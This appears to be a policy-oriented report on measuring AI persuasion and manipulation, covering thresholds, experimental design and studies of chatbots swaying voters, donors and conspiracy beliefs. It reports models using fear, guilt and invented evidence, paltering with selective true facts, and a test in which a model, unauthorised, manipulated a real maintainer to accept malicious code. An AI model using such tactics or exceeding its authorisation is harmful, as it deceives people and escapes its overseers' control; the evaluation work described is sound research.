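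OpenAI's and Google's own rules give them more discretion over outside testing than the EU Code does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for third-party evaluation if the company decides a release warrants deeper testing and if evaluators are available. Google says it may involve outsiders where appropriate.

### Does a success rate separate harm from good argument?

A Chinese risk framework from 2025 sets a "yellow line", or warning level, at 60% successful persuasion. Because the line is a number rather than a vague description, anyone can check whether a model has crossed it. It also applies to both sides of a question. But the threshold doesn't distinguish manipulation from a good argument.

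Suppose a chatbot that gives only accurate reasons for the tax convinces 65 out of 100 undecided people, while another that invents a study convinces 45. A threshold set between those two figures would flag the chatbot that gave accurate reasons and miss the one that made up evidence. It would probably also flag a chatbot that told people the correct closing date, since nearly everybody would be convinced.

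The rate also depends on choices unrelated to the model. Undecided people are easier to persuade than committed opponents, and opinions on an obscure tax are easier to change than opinions on abortion. "Successful" could mean a shift of one point on a scale or a changed vote. Without a control group, the rate includes people who would have changed their minds anyway.

A neutral threshold may still affect the two sides unequally. If the case for the tax is better, an honest chatbot may succeed 65% of the time when arguing for it and 50% when arguing against it. A provider told to stay below 60% would then have to weaken only the case in favour. The rule as written passes the reversal test, but it penalises the side with the better evidence.

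A more useful test would give the same model the same topic under two conditions. In the first it may use any means, and in the second it must keep to accurate statements and open argument. If it convinces 62% of people in the first condition and 60% in the second, nearly all of its persuasive power comes from legitimate reasons. If the figures are 62% and 35%, manipulation probably accounts for much of the difference, unless the restriction also made the model argue clumsily. The assessor can limit the difference without limiting how persuasive an honest argument may be.

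Using a 60% threshold to prompt a closer look does little damage. A high success rate is a reason to read the transcripts and find out how the model achieved it. Treating the threshold as proof of harm would do more damage, because the easiest way to get back below it is to make the model argue badly.

### Fixing the level before the test

Any threshold contains a judgement about how much harm people should tolerate. Whoever sets it should do so before seeing the results, when nobody knows which side it will hurt. Suppose a chatbot moves people's opinions 9 points when it argues against a tax and 7 points when it argues for it. If the limit is then set at 8 points, only the arguments against the tax exceed it. The same limit set a year earlier might have had the same effect, but nobody could have chosen it for that purpose.

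A company that has spent heavily on a model and finds that it scores 12 will, by contrast, be tempted to set the limit at 15. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework guards against this in its tracked categories by fixing "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, although OpenAI's staff then weigh the results with other evidence. The European Commission's chapter requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, which is hard to do if the next tier doesn't exist yet.

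Choosing the topics after seeing the results is as harmful as choosing the limit then. If an assessor tests an even-handed chatbot on 20 independent topics and flags any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one topic is flagged, a hostile politician can publicise only that topic, and the provider can publicise only the other 19. The assessor should name the topics and the correction for multiple tests before collecting any data.

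For the town's vote, an assessor could write the following rules down in advance, with invented numbers:

- The provider must fix the chatbot if more than 1 in 1,000 answers about voting procedure give a wrong date, place or requirement.
- It must also fix the chatbot if graders find false identities, invented qualifications or made-up deadlines in more than 1% of political conversations. Only graders who have passed the reversal test count.
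- If unrestricted conversations move people at least 5 points more than honest ones do, the assessor examines the transcripts to find out why.
- The assessor publishes how far honest argument moves people on each side but sets no limit on it.

People can dispute every figure in these rules without disagreeing about second homes. Someone who thinks one wrong date in 1,000 is too many can argue for a limit of one in 10,000, which protects supporters and opponents alike.

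Early thresholds will sometimes be wrong. A test may prove too easy, or the transcripts may show an unlisted technique. The assessor can change the rules for the next round, publish the reason, and still report how the current model did under the old ones. The Code already requires companies to keep a changelog of revisions to their safety frameworks. Extending this requirement to alert thresholds would let outsiders see whether a company changed a threshold just after its own model had crossed it.

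## Measuring how persuasive a model is

The rules for the town's vote depend partly on how many points a conversation moves people, which an assessor can measure with a randomised experiment. Researchers have run such experiments with tens of thousands of people, mostly following the same steps.

### The standard experiment

Suppose an assessor wants to know how persuasively a chatbot argues for the tax on second homes.

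1. The assessor **preregisters** the experiment by posting a dated public plan that names the topics, the groups and the analysis, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the results.
2. Participants **rate their agreement**, from 0 to 100, with a few statements such as "The town should tax second homes". An average of several ratings is less erratic than a single one.
3. A computer **assigns each participant at random** to a persuasive conversation about the tax or a neutral one about something like gardening.
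4. After the conversation, participants **rate the same statements again**.
5. The assessor **compares the final ratings** of the two groups, usually adjusting for the ratings people gave at the start.

If the persuasive group's average rises from 45 to 57 and the neutral group's rises from 45 to 47, the effect is 10 points. The other 2 points would have appeared anyway, perhaps because answering questions about the tax made people think about it.

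Researchers call the neutral conversation an *active control*. If the control group did nothing instead, the groups would also differ in how long they had spent typing and how bored they were. Even with an active control, people who have just read ten minutes of argument for the tax can guess what the researchers expect, and some will answer accordingly. Asking them again months later helps, because few will still be trying to please the researchers.

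Dropouts can also bias the comparison. If the chatbot annoys opponents of the tax so much that they quit, the people who remain will look more persuaded than they are. Assessors should report how many people left each group.

The chatbot should argue each topic from both sides, and each participant should be randomly assigned to hear one. Otherwise the result reflects the appeal of the position as well as the model's skill. Randomising also has an ethical purpose. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), researchers who tested chatbots during real election campaigns randomised the side so that their experiments would not shift opinion overall.

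Asking people how persuasive a text seems is cheaper, but it measures their impression of the text rather than its effect on their views. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) showed crowdworkers human arguments that had changed someone's mind on an online forum, alongside arguments by older language models. In 83% of cases the workers judged the model's argument more likely to change that person's view, but nobody tested whether it would have. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cites earlier research in which making people like a message more did not necessarily change their attitudes.

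### How many people it takes

The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect, δ, that the assessor wants to detect. The standard deviation of people's ratings, σ, measures how widely the ratings vary. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' average ratings has a standard error of √(2σ²/n).

To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual 5% significance test, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. That is 1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. Solving for n gives

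n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

*Sixteen S-squared over D-squared* (Lehr, 1992) gives a rough estimate of the number of people needed in each group as 16 times the squared standard deviation, divided by the squared effect size. If the standard deviation is 20 points, detecting a 2-point effect takes 16 × 400 / 4 = 1,600 people per group. A 10-point effect takes only 64, so a small study can show that a chatbot persuades people, but not which of two similar chatbots is more persuasive.

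Adjusting for people's first ratings reduces the number of people the experiment needs. If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance in final ratings, and 576 people per group are enough.

Comparing the two sides of a topic requires more participants than measuring one side, because both effects are uncertain. Without the adjustment, detecting a 2-point gap between the effects of the case for the tax and the case against it takes about 3,200 people on each side and 6,400 in a shared control group. A small study that finds no difference between the sides is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot argues both equally well.

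### Earlier results were mixed

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared models with human persuaders. It found no significant overall difference. The models' average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. People were about as persuasive as the models, so the small difference doesn't mean that the models failed to persuade anyone.

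The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. The model, the format of the conversation and the subject together accounted for most of the variation, but seven studies are too few to say much about any one factor.

The average also reflects an earlier generation of technology. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven of the twelve, people read a single message instead of having a conversation.

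Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether conversation makes models more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. A much larger study the same year found that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

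### What makes a model more persuasive

That larger study, the UK one Simon describes, is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers count 76,977 participants across three experiments, but these were 42,357 individuals, some of whom took part more than once. The researchers instructed the 19 models to argue for positions drawn from a politically balanced set of 707.

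The researchers varied several things that people had suspected of making AI persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several draft replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same, in commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to stress facts and evidence | 2.3 |
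| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The 3.5-point gain came from *post-training*, the further training developers use to shape a model's behaviour. OpenAI had changed its post-training between the two versions of GPT-4o, in ways that outsiders can't see. For their own post-training, the researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to pick from at least 12 drafts at each turn. This made a small open model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

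An assessor therefore can't infer persuasiveness from a model's size, and has to test again after each substantial update. Two versions of the same product can differ in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, which weakens the case for the EU Code's exception for models that are "similarly safe" to an earlier one. Testing only the largest models would miss small ones that someone has adapted for persuasion.

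Personalisation had less effect than many people feared. None of the three methods tested, some of which used a person's age, party and stated reasons, added more than one point. Storytelling was less persuasive than facts and evidence. Two techniques that campaigners use, drawing people out about their views before arguing and appealing to their moral values, were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The researchers caution that these techniques may work better when a human uses them.

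The conversations with the largest number of checkable claims were the most persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in that effect across all conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had post-trained.

Some of what made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to stress facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also looked at the combinations of model, training and instructions that they expected to persuade most. These moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points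 if they had started out opposed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by misleading them. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not add to persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that worked on the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that has to produce a lot of facts may run out of reliable ones.

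Providers can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness, at least in some cases. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by nearly 5 percentage points without significantly changing how persuasive the models were.

### Voters in three countries

People may hold their views about candidates more firmly than their views about policies. A study by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature* tested chatbots during three national campaigns. In the American sample, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

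According to Waldron, when the chatbots focused on policy, the one supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Preventing the model from using facts made it much less persuasive.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the participants exchanged only three rounds of messages with the model, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. In Massachusetts, the same team tested arguments about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and found effects above 10 points. Of the experiments, this one is the closest to the town's vote on second homes, and it suggests that people are easier to persuade about an unfamiliar proposal than about a presidential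 candidate.

An assessor shouldn't treat unequal effects, such as the 3.9 and 1.5 points in the American results, as proof of slant, because the two chatbots were talking to different groups of voters about different candidates. The model may have argued better for Harris, but people likely to vote for Trump may also have known less about her policies and so had more to learn.

The researchers also found that chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Because this result could reflect bias in the fact-checker, they repeated the check with politically balanced groups of ordinary people and got the same result. Vargiu and Nai see a risk that even models instructed to be truthful will spread errors unevenly because of gaps in their knowledge. This would harm both the voters who hear the less accurate case and the candidate it supports.

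### AI against expert persuaders

These studies compared chatbots with no persuasion at all, but for a campaign or a charity, the alternative to a chatbot is usually a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants discussed policy by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the active control condition, they chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

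The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They found the best amateurs by running a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all semifinalists or better at a big international tournament, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which ten policy positions everyone would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation.

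| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 14 points in the first two experiments, and by about 13 when the researchers pooled the first three. It led on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. The most persuasive individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, which was below AI's average.

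The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance, and AI was still clearly more persuasive.

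A small gain is roughly what we would expect from the *Science* study. A 54% increase in claims was only 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would add about half a point. An experiment with 43 debaters was unlikely to detect an effect that small.

Every persuader argued for the same position on each issue, so the design can compare persuaders but can't show whether a model would have done equally well arguing the opposite. To check for slant, an assessor would have to run all ten issues again with the positions reversed.

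### Does AI win by making more claims?

The elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one. AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The second experiment therefore tested a restricted AI that wrote messages about as long as the debaters' and waited a similar time before sending them.

The restriction removed AI's lead, leaving the restricted AI and the coached debaters with almost identical effects, although the margin of error allows a difference of about 1.6 points either way. It also reduced AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. When people rated their partner afterwards, the restricted AI's ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned, and about half as much for how well they felt understood.

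Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes largely from how much information it delivers. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between humans and AI. The number of claims also predicted the effect better than word count did.

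This is a good explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages changed several things at once. The researchers acknowledge that a long message arriving instantly also gives readers less time to think of objections. To separate these possibilities, an assessor would have to vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

The number of claims also can't fully explain why the restricted AI tied with the coached debaters. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation after coaching, while the restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Perhaps debaters choose their claims more carefully, or people respond to something else in a human's messages.

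How persuaded people are may also depend on whether they think they are talking to a person or an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. The first group argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. This can't explain AI's lead over the debaters if participants in that comparison had no idea which they were talking to, but some may have guessed. The experiments also suggest that telling people they are talking to an AI won't necessarily protect them from being persuaded.

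### Donations, and what remained months later

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

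These donations are better evidence than a rating because the participants gave up real money. But a pound that someone has just received for taking part in a study is easy to give away, so the result is weak evidence about votes or large donations.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again for a follow-up they had not preregistered. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations.

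| | Effect straight after | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The remaining 0.4-point effect for the humans could be due to chance. The AI's remaining 1.9-point effect probably wasn't, but its margin of error runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points. When given a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI no longer donated a detectably larger share of it.

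Together with the earlier studies, this gives a rough idea of how quickly the effect fades. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after most of a year. The studies used different models and topics, so the figures don't show a single rate of decay. Still, an assessor who reports only the immediate effect will overstate how much a single conversation changes someone's views in the long term. If the conversation takes place just before a vote, however, the immediate effect is what matters.

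### What these experiments can't show

All the large experiments paid people to take part. Participants in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they averaged seven, which suggests that many were interested. But they had already agreed to join a study. A campaign would have to find a way to hold someone's attention for 14 minutes on housing policy when they had opened the chatbot to plan dinner.

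Participants were also volunteers from an online research platform, and in the 2026 study many took part several times. AI's lead held in participants' first sessions and in nearly all the subgroups the researchers examined. However, data from volunteers cannot show how people who avoid such studies would have responded.

The human persuaders were strangers who could only type, and they might have done better face to face or with people who already knew and trusted them. The software also prevented them from pasting in text or starting a reply while they waited. Hackenburg and colleagues did this to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, but a real campaign can give its volunteers prepared answers to paste. Since AI's advantage depends so much on speed and length, part of it may come from these restrictions.

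Participants also heard only one side before giving their rating, whereas voters in a town hear from the builders as well as the council. If both campaigns used equally good chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out.

Finally, these experiments measure how well models persuade when researchers tell them to, not how often a chatbot tries to persuade someone who only asked what time voting closes. The 14 points are an estimate of what a model instructed to persuade could achieve with an attentive reader, so it would be wrong to multiply them by the number of chatbot users.

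Outsiders can check most of this. Hackenburg and colleagues published the data behind the 2026 results, but only 24 of the conversations. They withheld the rest because the transcripts contain personal information and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. These are good reasons, but other researchers can't check whether the automated system counted claims correctly in the withheld conversations.

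### Why a high score is not itself a harm

If models persuade mainly by giving people information, then a model that informs people well will get a high persuasion score. A chatbot that makes 20 true claims about a tax could get the same score as one that makes 20 claims, six of them false.

An assessor has to check the claims separately, because asking Ana and Ben wouldn't reveal much about their accuracy. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned a lot, as did those who heard more accurate ones.

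A model that is more persuasive than every human debater may still do no harm. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Whether people end up better or worse informed depends on what the chatbot replaces. Talking to a fairly accurate chatbot may inform someone better than reading a misleading leaflet, but less well than reading the council's budget.

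It is still reasonable to worry about high scores, because a very persuasive model gives power to whoever controls it. Even if its output is all true, that person chooses which facts to include and which causes to promote. Small groups could also gain, since a charity or residents' association that can't afford canvassers might be able to afford a chatbot. A persuasion score isn't enough to tell which effect is larger, because it doesn't measure who has access to the model.

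The score is still worth measuring because it shows how much would be at stake if someone misused the model or if its claims were false. For the town's vote, the assessor should publish the effect for each side of the tax with its margin of error, the number of claims the chatbot made and the share that were accurate, and how much of the effect remained some months later. Supporters and opponents of the tax could both use those figures without having to accept that 10 points is too many.

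## Testing for manipulation and falsehood

A model may score high on persuasion because it makes good arguments, so an assessor who wants to avoid judging opinions has to test how it persuades people as well as how much. Checking accuracy is only part of that test, because a model can persuade people through fear or guilt without saying anything false.

Propensity, or how often a chatbot uses manipulative means, and efficacy, or whether those means work, need separate tests. Evaluators can measure propensity from transcripts, but measuring efficacy requires an experiment with people.

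A count of persuasive techniques is a poor measure of manipulation if the list includes legitimate ones, such as giving reasons. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3, and had a model search the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one, compared with 63% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit. But the models' most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of their replies and 23% of the human ones. Humans used negative emotion more, and only humans made threats. The total makes the models look more manipulative than people, largely because they gave more reasons.

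### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used a much shorter list. With advice from outside academics, the Google DeepMind team chose eight cues from the earlier catalogue by El-Sayed and colleagues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger;
- maligning a group of people as outsiders;
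- making users doubt the people and institutions around them;
- making users doubt their own memory or judgement;
- promises that the speaker can't keep;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a national policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two health supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one option. Another third talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option and was instructed not to deceive. The rest also talked to Gemini, which had a similar goal but was instructed to use the manipulative cues.

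Participants could then act on their views by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up part of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

The team measured propensity only in the policy conversations, where it had checked its automated grader. Gemini used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when told to use them and in 8.8% when given only the goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning. The 8.8% rate applies to a chatbot with a hidden agenda, such as one a lobby might set up, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary answers contain these cues. The rate was 1.9% in simulated conversations where Gemini only had to help someone decide.

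The researchers measured efficacy by comparing the odds of each outcome after talking to Gemini with the odds after reading the cards. Among people who started on the other side of a policy, 31% switched after reading the cards and 46% after talking to Gemini when it was given only a goal. The odds of switching are the share who switched divided by the share who didn't, or about 0.46 for the cards and 0.84 for Gemini. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83.

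| Subject | Switched sides: goal only | Switched sides: told to use cues | Gave up money: goal only | Gave up money: told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.83 | 2.10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance | 3.05 | 3.44 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| Health | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

A ratio of 1 means Gemini did no better than the cards. The money results for policy and health could be due to chance, and so could the 0.79.

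In the policy conversations, telling Gemini to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with cues, but it raised the share of people who switched only from 46% to about 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that most of Gemini's influence on policy views did not depend on the eight cues. The test is close to the comparison between honest and unrestricted argument that an assessor needs for the town's vote, but it isn't perfect, because the version given only a goal still used some of the cues.

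In health, by contrast, the instruction made participants more likely to switch (55% did, compared with 41% without it). However, participants found the version without the instruction less helpful and less knowledgeable, so fewer of them may have switched because it was dull.

Individual cues did not consistently predict success either. People were less likely to move in the direction Gemini was pushing in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple tests. Gemini may have appealed to fear because people were already resisting. An assessor can't substitute a cue count for an experiment, or infer from a small effect that the chatbot behaved well.

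Results from one country were a poor predictor of results in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in the UK or the US differed detectably from those in India. Participants in India strengthened their existing policy views less often but were more willing to sign or donate.

The grading is the weakest part of the study. The automated grader was right 95% of the time on clear cases, but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, experts agreed with the grader only slightly more than chance, and they agreed with ordinary people no more than chance. The most common cues, including appeals to fear, are also among the hardest to grade neutrally. Since Gemini argued both for and against each policy, an assessor repeating the study could publish the rate for each side and run the reversal test on the grader.

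### Counting attempts

The DeepMind team could experiment on people because little was at stake, but nobody could ethically test recruitment to a terrorist group that way. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, therefore measured whether models try to persuade, regardless of whether they succeed. In their Attempt to Persuade Eval, one model plays a user who rejects a statement, and the model under test is told to change the user's mind. Another model then grades each reply as an attempt, a refusal or neither.

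The 600 statements fall into six equal groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts such as mass murder that no political side defends. The researchers used twelve models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o4-mini
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus
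- **Alibaba:** Qwen3-32b
- **Meta:** Llama 3.1 8B

Every model tested argued for the harmless statements. On the most serious harmful acts, o3, o4-mini, Llama and two of the Claude models nearly always refused, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to argue for them in around 30% of cases. GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused every time a user asked for direct help with the same acts. Its developers had evidently trained it not to help with these acts, but had not trained it to avoid encouraging them.

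Only some of these attempts count against a model. A model that argues for a tax when a user asks it to is working as intended, and a provider that tried to lower its model's score on controversial issues would make the model refuse to make political arguments. An assessor should therefore publish the results for the six groups separately and set limits only where people with opposing politics agree that the act is wrong.

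The automated grader agreed with human labellers 84% of the time. The humans agreed with one another least about harmless facts, perhaps because telling someone a fact looks much like persuading them of it. The grader also couldn't reliably rate on a fine scale how hard a model tried to persuade, so the test records only whether the model tried to persuade at all.

FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the work, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the later models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts to persuade after it showed the companies its results. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) then found near-zero rates for the most serious acts in GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, however, made an attempt about 90% of the time on its low reasoning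 setting and about 25% on its high one. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact model version and settings.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also found the model more prone to manipulate than earlier models, but reported no evidence that this made it more effective. Kowal and colleagues object that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, with error margins too wide for a firm conclusion. They are right that this result doesn't rule out an increase, but it doesn't establish one either.

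### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In both evaluations, the model had instructions to pursue a persuasive goal. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, removed the instruction from the Attempt to Persuade Eval and tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then trained it on about 1,000 arguments about harmless subjects, excluding any that were deliberately deceptive. After training, the rate at which it argued for conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%, and the rate at which it argued for the gravest acts rose from 0% to 4%.

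The researchers also tried strengthening traits such as sycophancy inside the running model, without further training, but this did not reliably increase its attempts. Training matters more for providers, because a company might train a shopping assistant to recommend products and never check how it responds when a customer mentions a conspiracy theory.

Results from one small model are weak evidence about the large models most people use. The scores also need careful interpretation because the untrained model already "attempted persuasion" on 91% of harmless facts, where a correct answer would naturally support the statement. The rise on conspiracy theories is more worrying because the simulated users had said they didn't believe these theories.

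AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in summer 2026 in which a model used manipulation to try to get the real maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Nobody had authorised the model to contact the maintainer. The incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but a test that only asks models to argue about set topics would miss it.

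### Talking people into conspiracy theories, and out of them

Manipulation by cue and manipulation by falsehood need different tests, because a false claim can sound calm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant rated their belief in the theory on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that argued for or against it.

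The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. The third used the ordinary version with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared four newer models. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
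|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models could lie, truth had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since it complied in 97% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory. The study had no control group, but the researchers cite similar earlier experiments in which beliefs hardly changed after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

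GPT-5.2, by contrast, promoted the theory in only 21% of cases. It declined outright in 16% and argued against the theory in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people it was instructed to convince, and only 3.6% of the model's claims in those conversations were false.

Corrections worked well. After the ordinary GPT-4o had promoted a theory, participants learned that the AI might have misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory dropped by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. But this correction was close to ideal, because it came immediately and the second model had the whole transcript. People misled by a chatbot at home are unlikely to get a correction like this.

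In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would share it. Arguments against a theory cut the proportion willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for a theory raised it by at most 9. Participants never posted anything, but the result suggests that people are more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe.

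The accuracy instruction reduced the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against it about the same. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory. In the rest, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It persuaded people mostly with true statements, choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would have explained them. Counting false claims doesn't detect this technique, which researchers call *paltering*.

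### Does grading accuracy make the assessor a judge of truth?

Testing for falsehood takes sides to some extent, because somebody has to decide what counts as false. That can be difficult even for conspiracy theories. An automated check rated 91% of the participants' theories false, but one of the topics was the hypothesis that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, on which American intelligence agencies have disagreed. A provider that trained its model to argue against everything labelled a conspiracy theory would be taking sides on an open question. The accuracy instruction is much better in this respect, because it lets a model argue for either side using true material.

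An assessor can rely less on judgement by grading only checkable factual claims. Costello and colleagues did this by sorting claims before scoring them. Conversations in the first three experiments contained about 35 claims on average, but only 12 or 13 were specific, checkable and relevant to the theory. The rest included vague generalities, inferences and political value judgements. For the town's vote, an assessor would grade "the tax is 2% of the property's value" but not "the tax is unfair to builders". This method leaves most of what the chatbot says ungraded.

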